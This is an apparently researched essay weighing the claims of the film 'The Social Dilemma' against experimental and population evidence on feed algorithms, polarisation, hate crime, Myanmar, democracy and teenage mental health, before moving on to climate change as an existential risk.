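*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one. A quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

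Turning off the algorithmic feed did not change people's political views, as in the Facebook experiment. Turning it on moved their views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy questions and current events. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not change whether the algorithmic feed was turned on or off.

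The most likely reason for the difference is that the ranked feed changed whom people followed. It introduced users to conservative activists, and some people followed them. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had used the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to.

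This gives the film's defenders a good answer to the null results from 2020. Facebook's users had lived with a ranked feed for years, and three months without it may have come too late to undo any effects. The answer is not conclusive, because only about 1,200 people in the X study started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it. People who change a default setting may react differently from those who leave it alone.

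The result supports step 4, but not quite in the way the film's argument requires. X's feed shifted some people, mostly Republicans and independents, toward more conservative positions, but it did not make them dislike their opponents more. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take longer than a few weeks to change.

There is no comparable experiment on the real YouTube. Liu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of it, showed people slanted recommendations, and found that this short-term exposure had only limited effects on their political opinions. The study doesn't show what longer exposure would do. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, also caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to the real ones.

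### Redesigned feeds

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of the feed experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension altered what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. They tested five replacements for the platforms' ranking rather than turning ranking off. One promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same while also demoting insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value, and a fourth replaced them with ones that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. The fifth added stories from 95 reliable news organisations.

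Averaged over all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Adding news and demoting outrage reduced polarisation most, by about 0.04 standard deviations each. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. But they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, and their wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change.

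An effect this small could be a fluke. The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time. But all five replacements pushed polarisation in the same direction, and two other experiments found effects of similar size, which makes the result more convincing. Piccardi and colleagues found theirs with a different sample. Stray and colleagues also mention an experiment in which Levy reduced the gap by about one degree by asking Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side.

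Another trial looked at what people believe about each other. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users of Bluesky, a rival to X, one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, one ranked posts by engagement, and one reduced the influence of people who post constantly. The engagement feed had roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it.

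People with the engagement feed came to see their networks as more hostile to the other party. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) says they overestimated the hostility. They also misjudged how acceptable other people found toxic posts, although the university's two accounts contradict each other on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. But they did not post, like or share differently from anyone else.

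This is probably the most useful experimental evidence for step 5, which is about trust and shared facts. A feed can give people a false picture of their neighbours without making them any angrier. Someone who wrongly thinks the other side is full of hatred has less reason to compromise with it. But Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks around an election is a short and heated period to test what people think of one another.

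### Leaving the platforms

Researchers can also pay people to stop using social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this before the 2018 American midterm elections, paying a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The study included 2,844 people, according to NDTV. Those who left reported slightly better wellbeing (by 0.09 standard deviations), became less polarised in their political views (by 0.16) and knew less about the news (by 0.19). The fall in polarisation came mainly from their views on issues, and their dislike of the other party did not fall significantly.

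The same economist and a larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 election with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. This time the effects on polarisation were close to zero. Wellbeing improved by 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.04 for people who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only one week. Deactivating Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

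Giving up Facebook made people a little happier, but the improvement may not last or apply at other times. Northeastern University lists several weaknesses of the 2020 study, including its reliance on self-reports and uneven dropout. NDTV reports that people also spent much of the time they saved on other apps. PsyPost describes a review that combined many experiments on taking a break from social media and found no significant improvement in good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life.

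Jaron Lanier fears that social media will destroy civilisation through "willful ignorance", but Americans who left Facebook in 2018 became less informed, which counts against the film's argument. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports the same effect on knowledge in France, where people deactivated Facebook during the 2022 presidential election. Knowing fewer facts about current events is different from believing conspiracy theories, though, and a well-informed person could still be wrong about something important.

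Leaving social media can even worsen people's opinions of other groups. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues studied Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which fought a war along ethnic lines in the 1990s. They had some users deactivate their accounts for the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when the researchers expected divisive posts to be at their worst. At the end of the week, those users had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than users who had stayed. The effect seemed to depend on where people lived. Someone in a town with only one ethnic group may meet members of other groups mainly online, so leaving Facebook removes that contact as well as the abusive posts.

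The Bosnian result suggests that findings from Americans, who make up most of the participants in this research, may not apply elsewhere. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* sets out a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut down on social media for two weeks. The study would measure their knowledge, wellbeing and attitudes to other groups, and test whether the effects depend on a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. Using the same design in every country would make the results much easier to compare than those of the studies done so far.

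### Why the results differ

The feed experiments look contradictory until we put their effects on affective polarisation next to each other:

| Platform and year | Change | Length | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | 3 months | Not significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months | Within 0.03 standard deviations of zero |
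| X, 2023 | Ranked feed switched on or off | 7 weeks | Not significant |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five replacement rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower (0.027 standard deviations) |

These results are more consistent than the headlines about them. Stray and colleagues found an effect small enough to fall within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. One experiment can miss an effect of this size and another can barely detect it without either being wrong.

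The size of the change to people's feeds matters too. In the Facebook experiment, people saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but most of those weren't political, since politics made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw. The number of uvcivil posts they saw fell by just over one a day. On X, Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with political feeds, who viewed an average of 158 posts a day. If a tenth of those were hostile and the extension hid nine tenths of them, each person saw roughly 14 fewer hostile posts a day. The two teams defined hostility differently, but a gap that large could easily explain why only one found an effect.

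Echo chambers and hostility are therefore different problems. Seeing posts mainly from people who agree with you seems to do little harm by itself. Reading contempt for the other side does some harm, but a chronological feed is a poor way to remove that contempt because it also shows people more political posts and more from unreliable sources.

The results also depend on which opinions researchers measure. Most Americans have settled feelings about the two parties but have given much less thought to a new criminal investigation or a foreign president. Gauthier and colleagues found changes only in opinions of the second kind, so they would have found no effect if they had measured only feelings about the parties.

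### Effects that individual experiments miss

An experiment on individuals measures the difference between two groups, so it can't detect anything that affects both of them equally. If ranking rewards attacks and politicians make more of them, as the Polish party did after 2018, people with chronological feeds hear the attacks too, on television or from their friends. The effect on the country could be large and still not show up in the experiment's results. The same goes for newspapers that write angrier headlines because those headlines do well on Facebook.

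*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) emphasises that social media users create and distribute content as well as consuming it. A person whose feed becomes calmer may therefore write calmer posts, which then calm their friends. A trial with a thousand participants scattered across a country includes hardly any of those friends, so it does not measure these knock-on effects.

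In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and the people who saw fewer of them wrote posts that were less toxic. But the Bluesky trial found no change in what people posted. A small number of users write most toxic posts, so calming the average reader may do little to reduce how many there are.

The central conclusion of *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) is that many people use social media because other people do, and that many would be better off if everyone used it less. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own may miss invitations that they would still get if their whole school quit. Experiments that pay individuals to deactivate their accounts measure the effect of quitting alone, so they could underestimate the benefit of everyone quitting together.

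Nyhan and colleagues also say that their three-month experiment could not capture the effects of years of earlier use. They found no sign that results varied with age or with how long someone had been on Facebook, which is weak evidence against a large build-up of effects over time. But no one has randomly assigned children to grow up with or without social media, and it is hard to see how anyone could run such an experiment.

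An experiment can measure a feed's effect on the average user accurately and still provide almost no evidence about the rare user who becomes violent. If a feed turned one user in 10,000 toward violence, we would expect about two such users among the 23,377 people in the Facebook experiment, too few to show up in an average. Among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in 2020, there would be about 23,000. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed the research on misinformation and found that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and that a narrow fringe with strong reasons to look for it accounts for much of the exposure. People in that fringe are probably also less likely than most to volunteer for a university study.

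### How large an effect remains possible

The experiments put limits on the direct effect. Over periods of a week to six months, changing Americans' feeds shifted their feelings about the other party by at most about three degrees out of 100 on the best estimates, and often had no detectable effect. Stray and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation in America has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, which would amount to 12 degrees in the two decades after Facebook's launch in 2004. A feed that reduced polarisation by 1.5 degrees would undo an eighth of that rise.

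Stray and colleagues expect a change made by the platforms themselves to do more. Their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it couldn't change what politicians and journalists choose to post. We can get a rough idea of how much these things might matter. Suppose each degree of change in people's attitudes leads, through what they then write and say, to a further r degrees in the attitudes of others. The effects add up to:

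total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − r)

If the direct effect is 1.5 degrees, the total effect is also 1.5 degrees when r = 0, 3 degrees (a quarter of the rise since 2004) when r = 0.5, and 12 degrees (the whole rise) when r = 0.875. None of these experiments measured r. It could even be negative, if other angry people took the place of those who calmed down.

So the experiments are consistent with feeds having caused anything from a small part of the rise to most of it, although the larger figures depend on strong knock-on effects that nobody has yet demonstrated. But a rise in dislike is not enough for the film's argument, which requires a society that can no longer solve its problems or, in Tim Kendall's version, one that fights a civil war. The six-month trial included direct questions about support for political violence, and changing people's feeds made no detectable difference to their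 answers.

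## Studies of whole populations: violence, democracy and teenage mental health

If a feed makes one user in 10,000 violent, an experiment on volunteers will almost certainly miss the effect, but crime records may show it. Such records, along with election results and national surveys, can also show effects that reach everyone at once, including people who never open the app. Step 5 of the film's argument is that changes across billions of users destroy shared facts and trust. That is a claim about whole societies, so this evidence tests it more directly than experiments on individuals do.

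### Outages in place of a coin toss

Economists cannot randomly choose which towns get Facebook, so they use accidental differences in access. Platforms and internet connections reached some places years before others, and they sometimes fail, often for reasons unrelated to how hostile or unhappy the local people are.

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, used them to study attacks on refugees in Germany, where about a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. They followed 4,466 municipalities for 111 weeks and measured three things:

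- Attacks: 3,335 incidents collected by two refugee-support groups, mostly damage to refugees' homes, but also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson.
- Facebook use: the share of residents who were active on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party that opposes immigration.
- How heated the subject was: the number of posts about refugees on that page each week, which ranged from 2 to 259.

Comparing towns isn't enough, because a town with many AfD followers may be more hostile to refugees anyway. Comparing weeks isn't enough either, because the same news story can provoke both posts and attacks. The method therefore combines the two comparisons. Here is how it works with invented numbers of attacks per 1,000 towns:

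| Week | Towns with many users | Towns with few users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Heated | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Heated, but Facebook is down | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The gap of 2 in a quiet week reflects lasting differences between the towns. In a heated week, the news can explain why attacks rise everywhere, but the gap also grows from 2 to 6. The gap may grow because hostile towns react more strongly to bad news. The outage tests this because it removes Facebook while the towns and the news stay the same. If the gap falls back to 2, Facebook was probably responsible for the extra attacks.

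The real data followed this pattern. When Facebook or the local internet failed, weeks with many anti-refugee posts no longer brought extra attacks in towns with many users. The link between posts and attacks also held when Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use by the number of people active on the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread eaten by Germans of all backgrounds. AfD posts about other subjects, such as the European Union, didn't predict attacks on refugees. The link also weakened in weeks when football, Brexit or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

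Attacks were rare, though, at about one per 150 towns each week. The local internet failures covered only a few hundred town-weeks, in which we would expect two or three attacks at the average rate, so that part of the result depends on very few events. The nationwide Facebook outages affected every town but fell in only about nine of the 111 weeks.

Müller and Schwarz say that social media doesn't create these crimes "out of thin air". They think it spreads hostility that has other sources. In the published version (2021), they add that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports, which fits the idea of an echo chamber.

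An outage also can't show whether Facebook adds attacks or only changes their timing. Someone who would have attacked a refugee hostel in March may do it in February because of something he read. A later study of a German law partly answers this objection. The law, known as NetzDG and passed in 2017, threatened platforms with fines of up to 50 million euros if they failed to delete clearly illegal posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that it reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. A permanent law is less likely than a one-day outage to merely postpone attacks. The result also counts against step 6, since Germany, a democracy with social media, recognised a problem and reduced it through legislation.

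### Hate crime in Russia

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) studied lasting effects by using the way VK, the Russian equivalent of Facebook, first spread. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, when he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. The first users were mostly his fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives from home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got VK sooner and had more users for years afterward. The researchers controlled for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later, so the remaining differences between cities were close to random.

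More VK users led to more hate crimes, but only in places that were already nationalist. In the cities where Rodina, a xenophobic party, had won the most votes in 2003, a 10 per cent increase in VK use raised hate crimes by 21.7 per cent. VK had no effect where Rodina had won the fewest votes. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people who already wanted to attack minorities to find each other. They could do that using search and group pages, without engagement-based ranking.

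Bursztyn and colleagues also wanted to know whether VK changed attitudes. Because people lie about prejudice, the researchers used a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without anyone having to admit it. Suppose half the participants say how many of four harmless statements they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements plus one about disliking some ethnic groups. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30 per cent of people agree with the extra statement.

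In the real survey, which had over 4,000 participants in 124 cities, a 10 per cent increase in VK use raised hidden hostility by 9.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of people were hostile, that would rise to about 33 per cent. But VK had no significant effect on how many people admitted to hostility when asked directly. In the paper's model, this is because VK polarises people in both directions. It also creates more people who despise xenophobia, so xenophobes have more reason to keep quiet. In the film, by contrast, people lose their inhibitions and express their hatred openly.

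These studies are good evidence that social media can increase violence against minorities. The worst outcome they support is hundreds or thousands of extra crimes in countries that continued to function. In Russia, total racist killings fell steeply after 2008 while VK was still growing, so other forces, such as the prosecution of violent gangs, outweighed any increase VK caused.

### Myanmar

The worst atrocity seriously linked to social media took place in Myanmar. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), from August 2017 the security forces killed thousands of the Muslim Rohingya minority, burned hundreds of villages and drove over 700,000 people into Bangladesh. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar recommended in 2018 that prosecutors investigate senior officers for genocide.

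In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, the human rights researcher Cynthia Wong says that Facebook gave the military a new way to manipulate the public and incite violence. How far this supports the film depends on whether Facebook only hosted propaganda and failed to remove it, or also recommended it to people who wouldn't otherwise have seen it, because only recommendation depends on the software that the film is about.

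Facebook hosted the propaganda. Phone shops often installed the app and opened an account for the buyer, so for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, used his page during the killings to declare that the country had no Rohingya race. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes how the army also spread its messages covertly, through pages that looked like independent news and opinion, which Facebook eventually removed. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examines 43 pages from the second half of 2017 to trace the army's part in spreading hatred.

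The evidence that Facebook failed to remove hate speech is just as strong. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. That July, a false rape accusation on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Activists also travelled to California to warn the company that it risked contributing to genocide.

Even the UN investigators couldn't get Facebook to remove a dangerous post through the normal channels. The post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with them, and people replied that someone should kill him. The investigators reported it four times, and each time Facebook answered that it didn't break the rules. They got it removed weeks later through a personal contact at the company, but found at least 16 copies several months after that. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough.

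Hate speech has continued on social media in Myanmar since the scandal. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that monitors found 612 posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok that international law would allow or require governments to restrict.

The evidence on recommendation is weaker. Amnesty's central accusation is that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya before and during the atrocities. Much of the evidence for this comes from internal documents about how Facebook's ranking worked in general. Activists also described a problem with "flower speech" stickers, a pack of peaceful images that Facebook released for people to post under hateful messages. They came to believe that the software counted each sticker as engagement and showed the hateful message to more people. We would expect engagement-based ranking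 to do this, but the activists couldn't see the ranking system and were inferring its behavior from the results.

The most direct evidence dates from 2020, when Facebook investigated a video by Wirathu, a monk who had led the campaign against Muslims and whom the company had supposedly banned two years before. Amnesty International reports that over 70 per cent of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. Facebook's staff concluded that they were actively recommending the content. But according to the same document, chaining produced 53 per cent of all the time people in Myanmar spent on video. Views and time are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the software recommended Wirathu's video somewhat more than the average one, and recommended nearly all videos heavily. It's reasonable to infer that something similar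 happened in 2017, when Facebook already ranked its feed by engagement, but nobody has published figures for that year.

Nor has anyone shown how much of the killing depended on Facebook. In March 2018 the chair of the UN mission, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission's report later that year was more cautious, calling the role "significant" and asking for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood", and warned against overestimating Facebook's part. Facebook had paid for that assessment, although BSR kept editorial control, and Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) complained that it avoided the hard questions the UN had raised. BSR also recommended that Facebook study how hate speech spreads in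 Myanmar, so evidently the company either hadn't done this or hadn't finished.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station calling for the murder of Tutsis in 1994 with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10 per cent of the participation in the genocide to the station. If Facebook had a similar effect in Myanmar, it would share responsibility for a very large number of deaths, but most of the violence would have happened without it.

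The history of the Rohingya supports the same conclusion. The army drove around 200,000 of them into Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone in the country had a telephone. The UN mission named the military as the main perpetrator in 2017. It traced the army's methods to a counterinsurgency policy of the 1960s and found that the army had used them against other minorities too. Facebook probably made the public more willing to accept the 2017 campaign, and may have made the violence worse, but the generals had carried out other campaigns without Facebook.

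The Rohingya have not recovered. In 2022 most of those who had fled were still in refugee camps. A military court had sentenced seven soldiers to ten years in prison for killing ten Rohingya men in the village of Inn Din, but they were free within a year. None of the top generals had faced trial, and Min Aung Hlaing had seized power in a coup. The violence against the Rohingya is the strongest evidence that social media can contribute to mass killing, and anyone who dismisses the film's fears as a moral panic should have to explain it. But it was a regional atrocity, far short of even a global catastrophe, and the killers were soldiers under orders. The film predicts a different kind of disaster, in which a society breaks down because nobody can agree on the facts.

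### Kendall's civil war

Tim Kendall says in the film that he fears civil war "in the shortest time horizon". This is the easiest of the film's forecasts to check. He doesn't name a country but presumably means the United States. More than six years after the film's premiere, there has been no civil war there.

The United States hasn't been close to war by the usual definition, either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the standard records of armed conflict, defines war as fighting between organised sides that kills at least 1,000 people in a year. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 81 people murdered in politically motivated attacks in the United States between January 2020 and September 2025. That is about 14 a year, and most of the killers acted alone.

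Kendall was more accurate about the direction of events. In January 2021 a crowd that believed false claims about a stolen election broke into the Capitol. A gunman wounded Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2025 assassins killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the activist Charlie Kirk. The Capitol Police investigated 9,474 threats and other worrying statements against members of Congress and people around them in 2024, up from 3,939 in 2017. But Congress reconvened on the night of the Capitol attack and certified the election. The United States also survived worse violence before social media existed. The FBI counted about 2,500 bombings in 18 months in 1971 and 1972.

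Civil wars did break out elsewhere, including in Ethiopia in November 2020, two months after Netflix released the film. The Ethiopian war killed hundreds of thousands of people by some estimates, and human rights groups accuse Facebook of letting incitement spread there too. The war began as a struggle between the federal government and the party that ran the Tigray region, and the government cut off Tigray's internet for most of the war. It is hard to blame a breakdown in online conversation for a war between two armed governments, though propaganda may have inflamed people in the rest of the country.

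### Democracy "in every country, all at once"

Tristan Harris says in the film that the industry has built tools that "erode the fabric of society in every country, all at once". Joe Toscano adds that developed countries are "imploding on each other" and lists Germany, Spain, France, Brazil and Australia. This claim is useful because people in nearly all rich democracies use the same few platforms, so if the platforms are the main cause of division, dislike between parties should have risen in all of them.

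*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, combines four decades of surveys from 12 rich countries. Affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States. It rose more slowly in five others, including France and Canada, and fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and two of the countries on Toscano's list, Germany and Australia. So Robert Wiblin's impression that Australians hadn't become much angrier about politics was about right.

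Polarisation in America also began rising too early for social media to have started it. The gap between Americans' thermometer ratings of their own party and the other one was about 27 points in 1978 and 56 in 2020. Facebook appeared in 2004, 26 years into that 42-year period, so if the gap grew steadily, about three fifths of the growth came before Facebook. In an earlier paper, the same three economists found that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least.

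A forty-year trend can hide a recent worsening, and a country's polarisation might have fallen even further without social media. Harris's reply to Wiblin, that platforms amplify whatever division a country starts with, could still be true of the United States. But that is a claim about a few vulnerable countries, and he can't also use it to claim that social media is damaging every country at once.

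Dislike between parties is only one measure of a democracy's health. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy, most of which report correlations rather than causes. Digital media use was linked to more political participation and better access to information, often in autocracies and new democracies. It was also linked to lower trust in institutions, more populism and more polarisation, and these links were more pronounced in established democracies. The film's speakers, nearly all American, describe the distrust, populism and polarisation but leave out the gains in participation and access to information.

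Social media also has significant benefits. Bursztyn and colleagues cite studies in which it helped people organise protests against governments and reduced corruption by exposing it. In Myanmar, people told BSR that Facebook had greatly widened freedom of expression and let users complain about public services and get them fixed. One activist said they "desperately want Facebook to succeed" there.

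Better causal evidence on trust comes from the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for comfortable browsing. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the arrival of 3G with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When a region got 3G, its people became less likely to approve of their government. In Europe, governing parties lost votes, and populist parties were the only opposition parties to gain votes.

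Trust fell across much of the world for a common technological reason, which supports step 5, but less strongly than it first appears. 3G lowered approval only where the government didn't censor the internet, and lowered it most where the government censored newspapers and television. People with 3G were also quicker to notice real corruption scandals, so at least some of them lost trust because they had learned something true, which is the opposite of what the film describes. The study also measures mobile internet as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of social media from those of news sites.

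The worst outcome this evidence supports is a modest shift toward distrust and populist parties. Populists can do great damage in office, but the Philippines and Brazil, two democracies the film says were falling, both corrected their course while their citizens were among the heaviest users of social media in the world. In one clip the journalist Maria Ressa says of the Philippines that "democracy crumbled quickly". Its president at the time, Rodrigo Duterte, left office on schedule in 2022, and in 2025 the police arrested him and sent him to the International Criminal Court. The film also shows Brazil's 2018 election, which Jair Bolsonaro won amid heavy use of social media. He lost the next election, his supporters stormed government buildings, and in 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup. Neither country is a model democracy, and thousands of Filipinos died in Duterte's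 war on drugs.

### Teenage mental health

The film's most alarming statistics are about girls. Jonathan Haidt says that hospital admissions for self-harm in the United States rose by 62 per cent among older teenage girls and by 189 per cent among preteen girls, mostly after about 2010. He adds that suicide rose by 70 per cent among girls aged 15 to 19 and by 151 per cent among preteen girls, compared with the first decade of the century. "That pattern points to social media," he says, because these were the first children to have it in middle school. Kendall goes further, saying it's "plain as day" that the services are killing people.

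The timing suggests a link between social media and teenage suicide and self-harm, but it is limited evidence. American suicide rates had been rising among adults since about 2000, including among middle-aged men, who weren't comparing themselves with others on Instagram. Teenage suicide did not rise in many other rich countries where children had the same phones. American hospitals also changed how they code injuries in 2015, which made some self-harm more visible in the records, although that can't explain the rise in suicides.

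The best causal study uses Facebook's staged opening at colleges, which began at Harvard in February 2004. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Roee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that had just received Facebook with students at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they estimate is roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The most likely reason was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

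For most of that period Facebook was a directory of profiles with no news feed, ranked or unranked. So social media can make young people unhappier even when no software is choosing what they see. That is evidence against the platforms, but it doesn't fit the film's explanation. The study also provides little evidence about 12-year-olds or TikTok. A product that children now use for hours a day might easily do more harm than a college directory did.

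Haidt made the full case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that smartphones and social media "rewired" childhood between 2010 and 2015. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed it in *Nature* and wrote that the science doesn't support the claim that these technologies caused an epidemic. She objects mainly that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, which would produce the same correlation. Haidt replies that averages over all teenagers hide the harm to girls who use social media heavily, and that studies of individuals can't capture what happens when a whole school moves its social life online. His second point is a good one, just as paying one person to quit Instagram tells us little about what would happen if everyone quit together.

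Recent studies conflict. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use of social media went up, symptoms of depression tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms didn't lead to more use. This is evidence against Odgers's suggestion that the causation runs the other way. However, researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Luisa Fassi and colleagues (2025) found that British adolescents with a mental health condition spent about 50 minutes a day more on social media than others, which is consistent with causation in either direction. These results are easiest to reconcile if the average effect is small but some children suffer much more than the average.

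Australia may provide better evidence. In December 2025 it became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts on the major platforms. Researchers can now compare Australians just below the age limit with those just above it, and with children in similar countries, although many teenagers will find a way around the ban.

Suppose Haidt is entirely right and social media caused the whole rise in suicide among American girls aged 15 to 19. The earlier rate was about 3 per 100,000 a year, so a 70 per cent rise adds about 2 deaths per 100,000, or around 200 a year among ten million girls. Each death is a terrible loss, and many more girls would be living with depression. That harm could justify strict regulation by itself, but even a suicide rate a hundred times higher would not threaten the survival of the population.

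The harm would also have to be permanent. An anxious generation can still work, vote and raise children, and it can give those children different rules about phones. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year has already fallen, from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024. The pandemic had probably raised the 2021 figure, and the 2024 figure is still well above the levels of around 2010. But the rate fell while nearly all of these teenagers were still using social media.

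## How climate change could become an existential risk

Population studies link social media to hate crime, distrust and depression, but none shows how these would permanently end civilisation. Climate change will kill people, but it too is an existential risk only if it could lead to human extinction or to a collapse from which people could never recover.

### How much warming to expect

In its October 2026 report comparing the world's emissions with its climate targets, which it publishes every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects that current policies could bring 2.8°C of warming above pre-industrial levels this century, with further warming after that, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). If countries carry out the plans they submitted under the Paris Agreement, the projection falls to 2.6°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed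 to the report, gives 2.1°C as the most optimistic case, in which countries also meet all their net-zero targets.

UNEP usually states these figures as the level that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below. On that convention, current policies would most likely lead to warming of slightly less than 2.8°C, with a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C.

According to Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Stopped Being a Climate Catastrophist*, most climate scientists once expected about 5°C of warming by 2100 if nothing changed. UNEP's projection for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, as IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports. But the projection that assumes countries keep their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026, mainly because the United States reversed its climate policies.

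Emissions in 2025 were similar to those of 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes, after growing by 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade. UNEP says it is too soon to conclude that they are levelling off, and the world keeps warming for as long as emissions continue. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, states that every five years of delay at the current rate adds about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

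The other big unknown is *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows when the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so:

eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

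The 280 is the pre-industrial concentration in parts per million (ppm). Suppose emissions raise it to 600 ppm, which is 1.1 doublings:

| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 600 ppm |
|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.7°C |
| 3°C | 3.3°C |
| 4°C | 4.4°C |
| 5°C | 5.5°C |

The same emissions could therefore produce twice as much warming in one case as in another. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so temperatures in 2100 would be lower than these. The example also ignores other greenhouse gases.

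*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on worst cases, puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18 per cent. That looks too high given the IPCC's likely range, which leaves at most a 34 per cent chance of a value outside it, and part of that is the chance of a value below 2.5°C.

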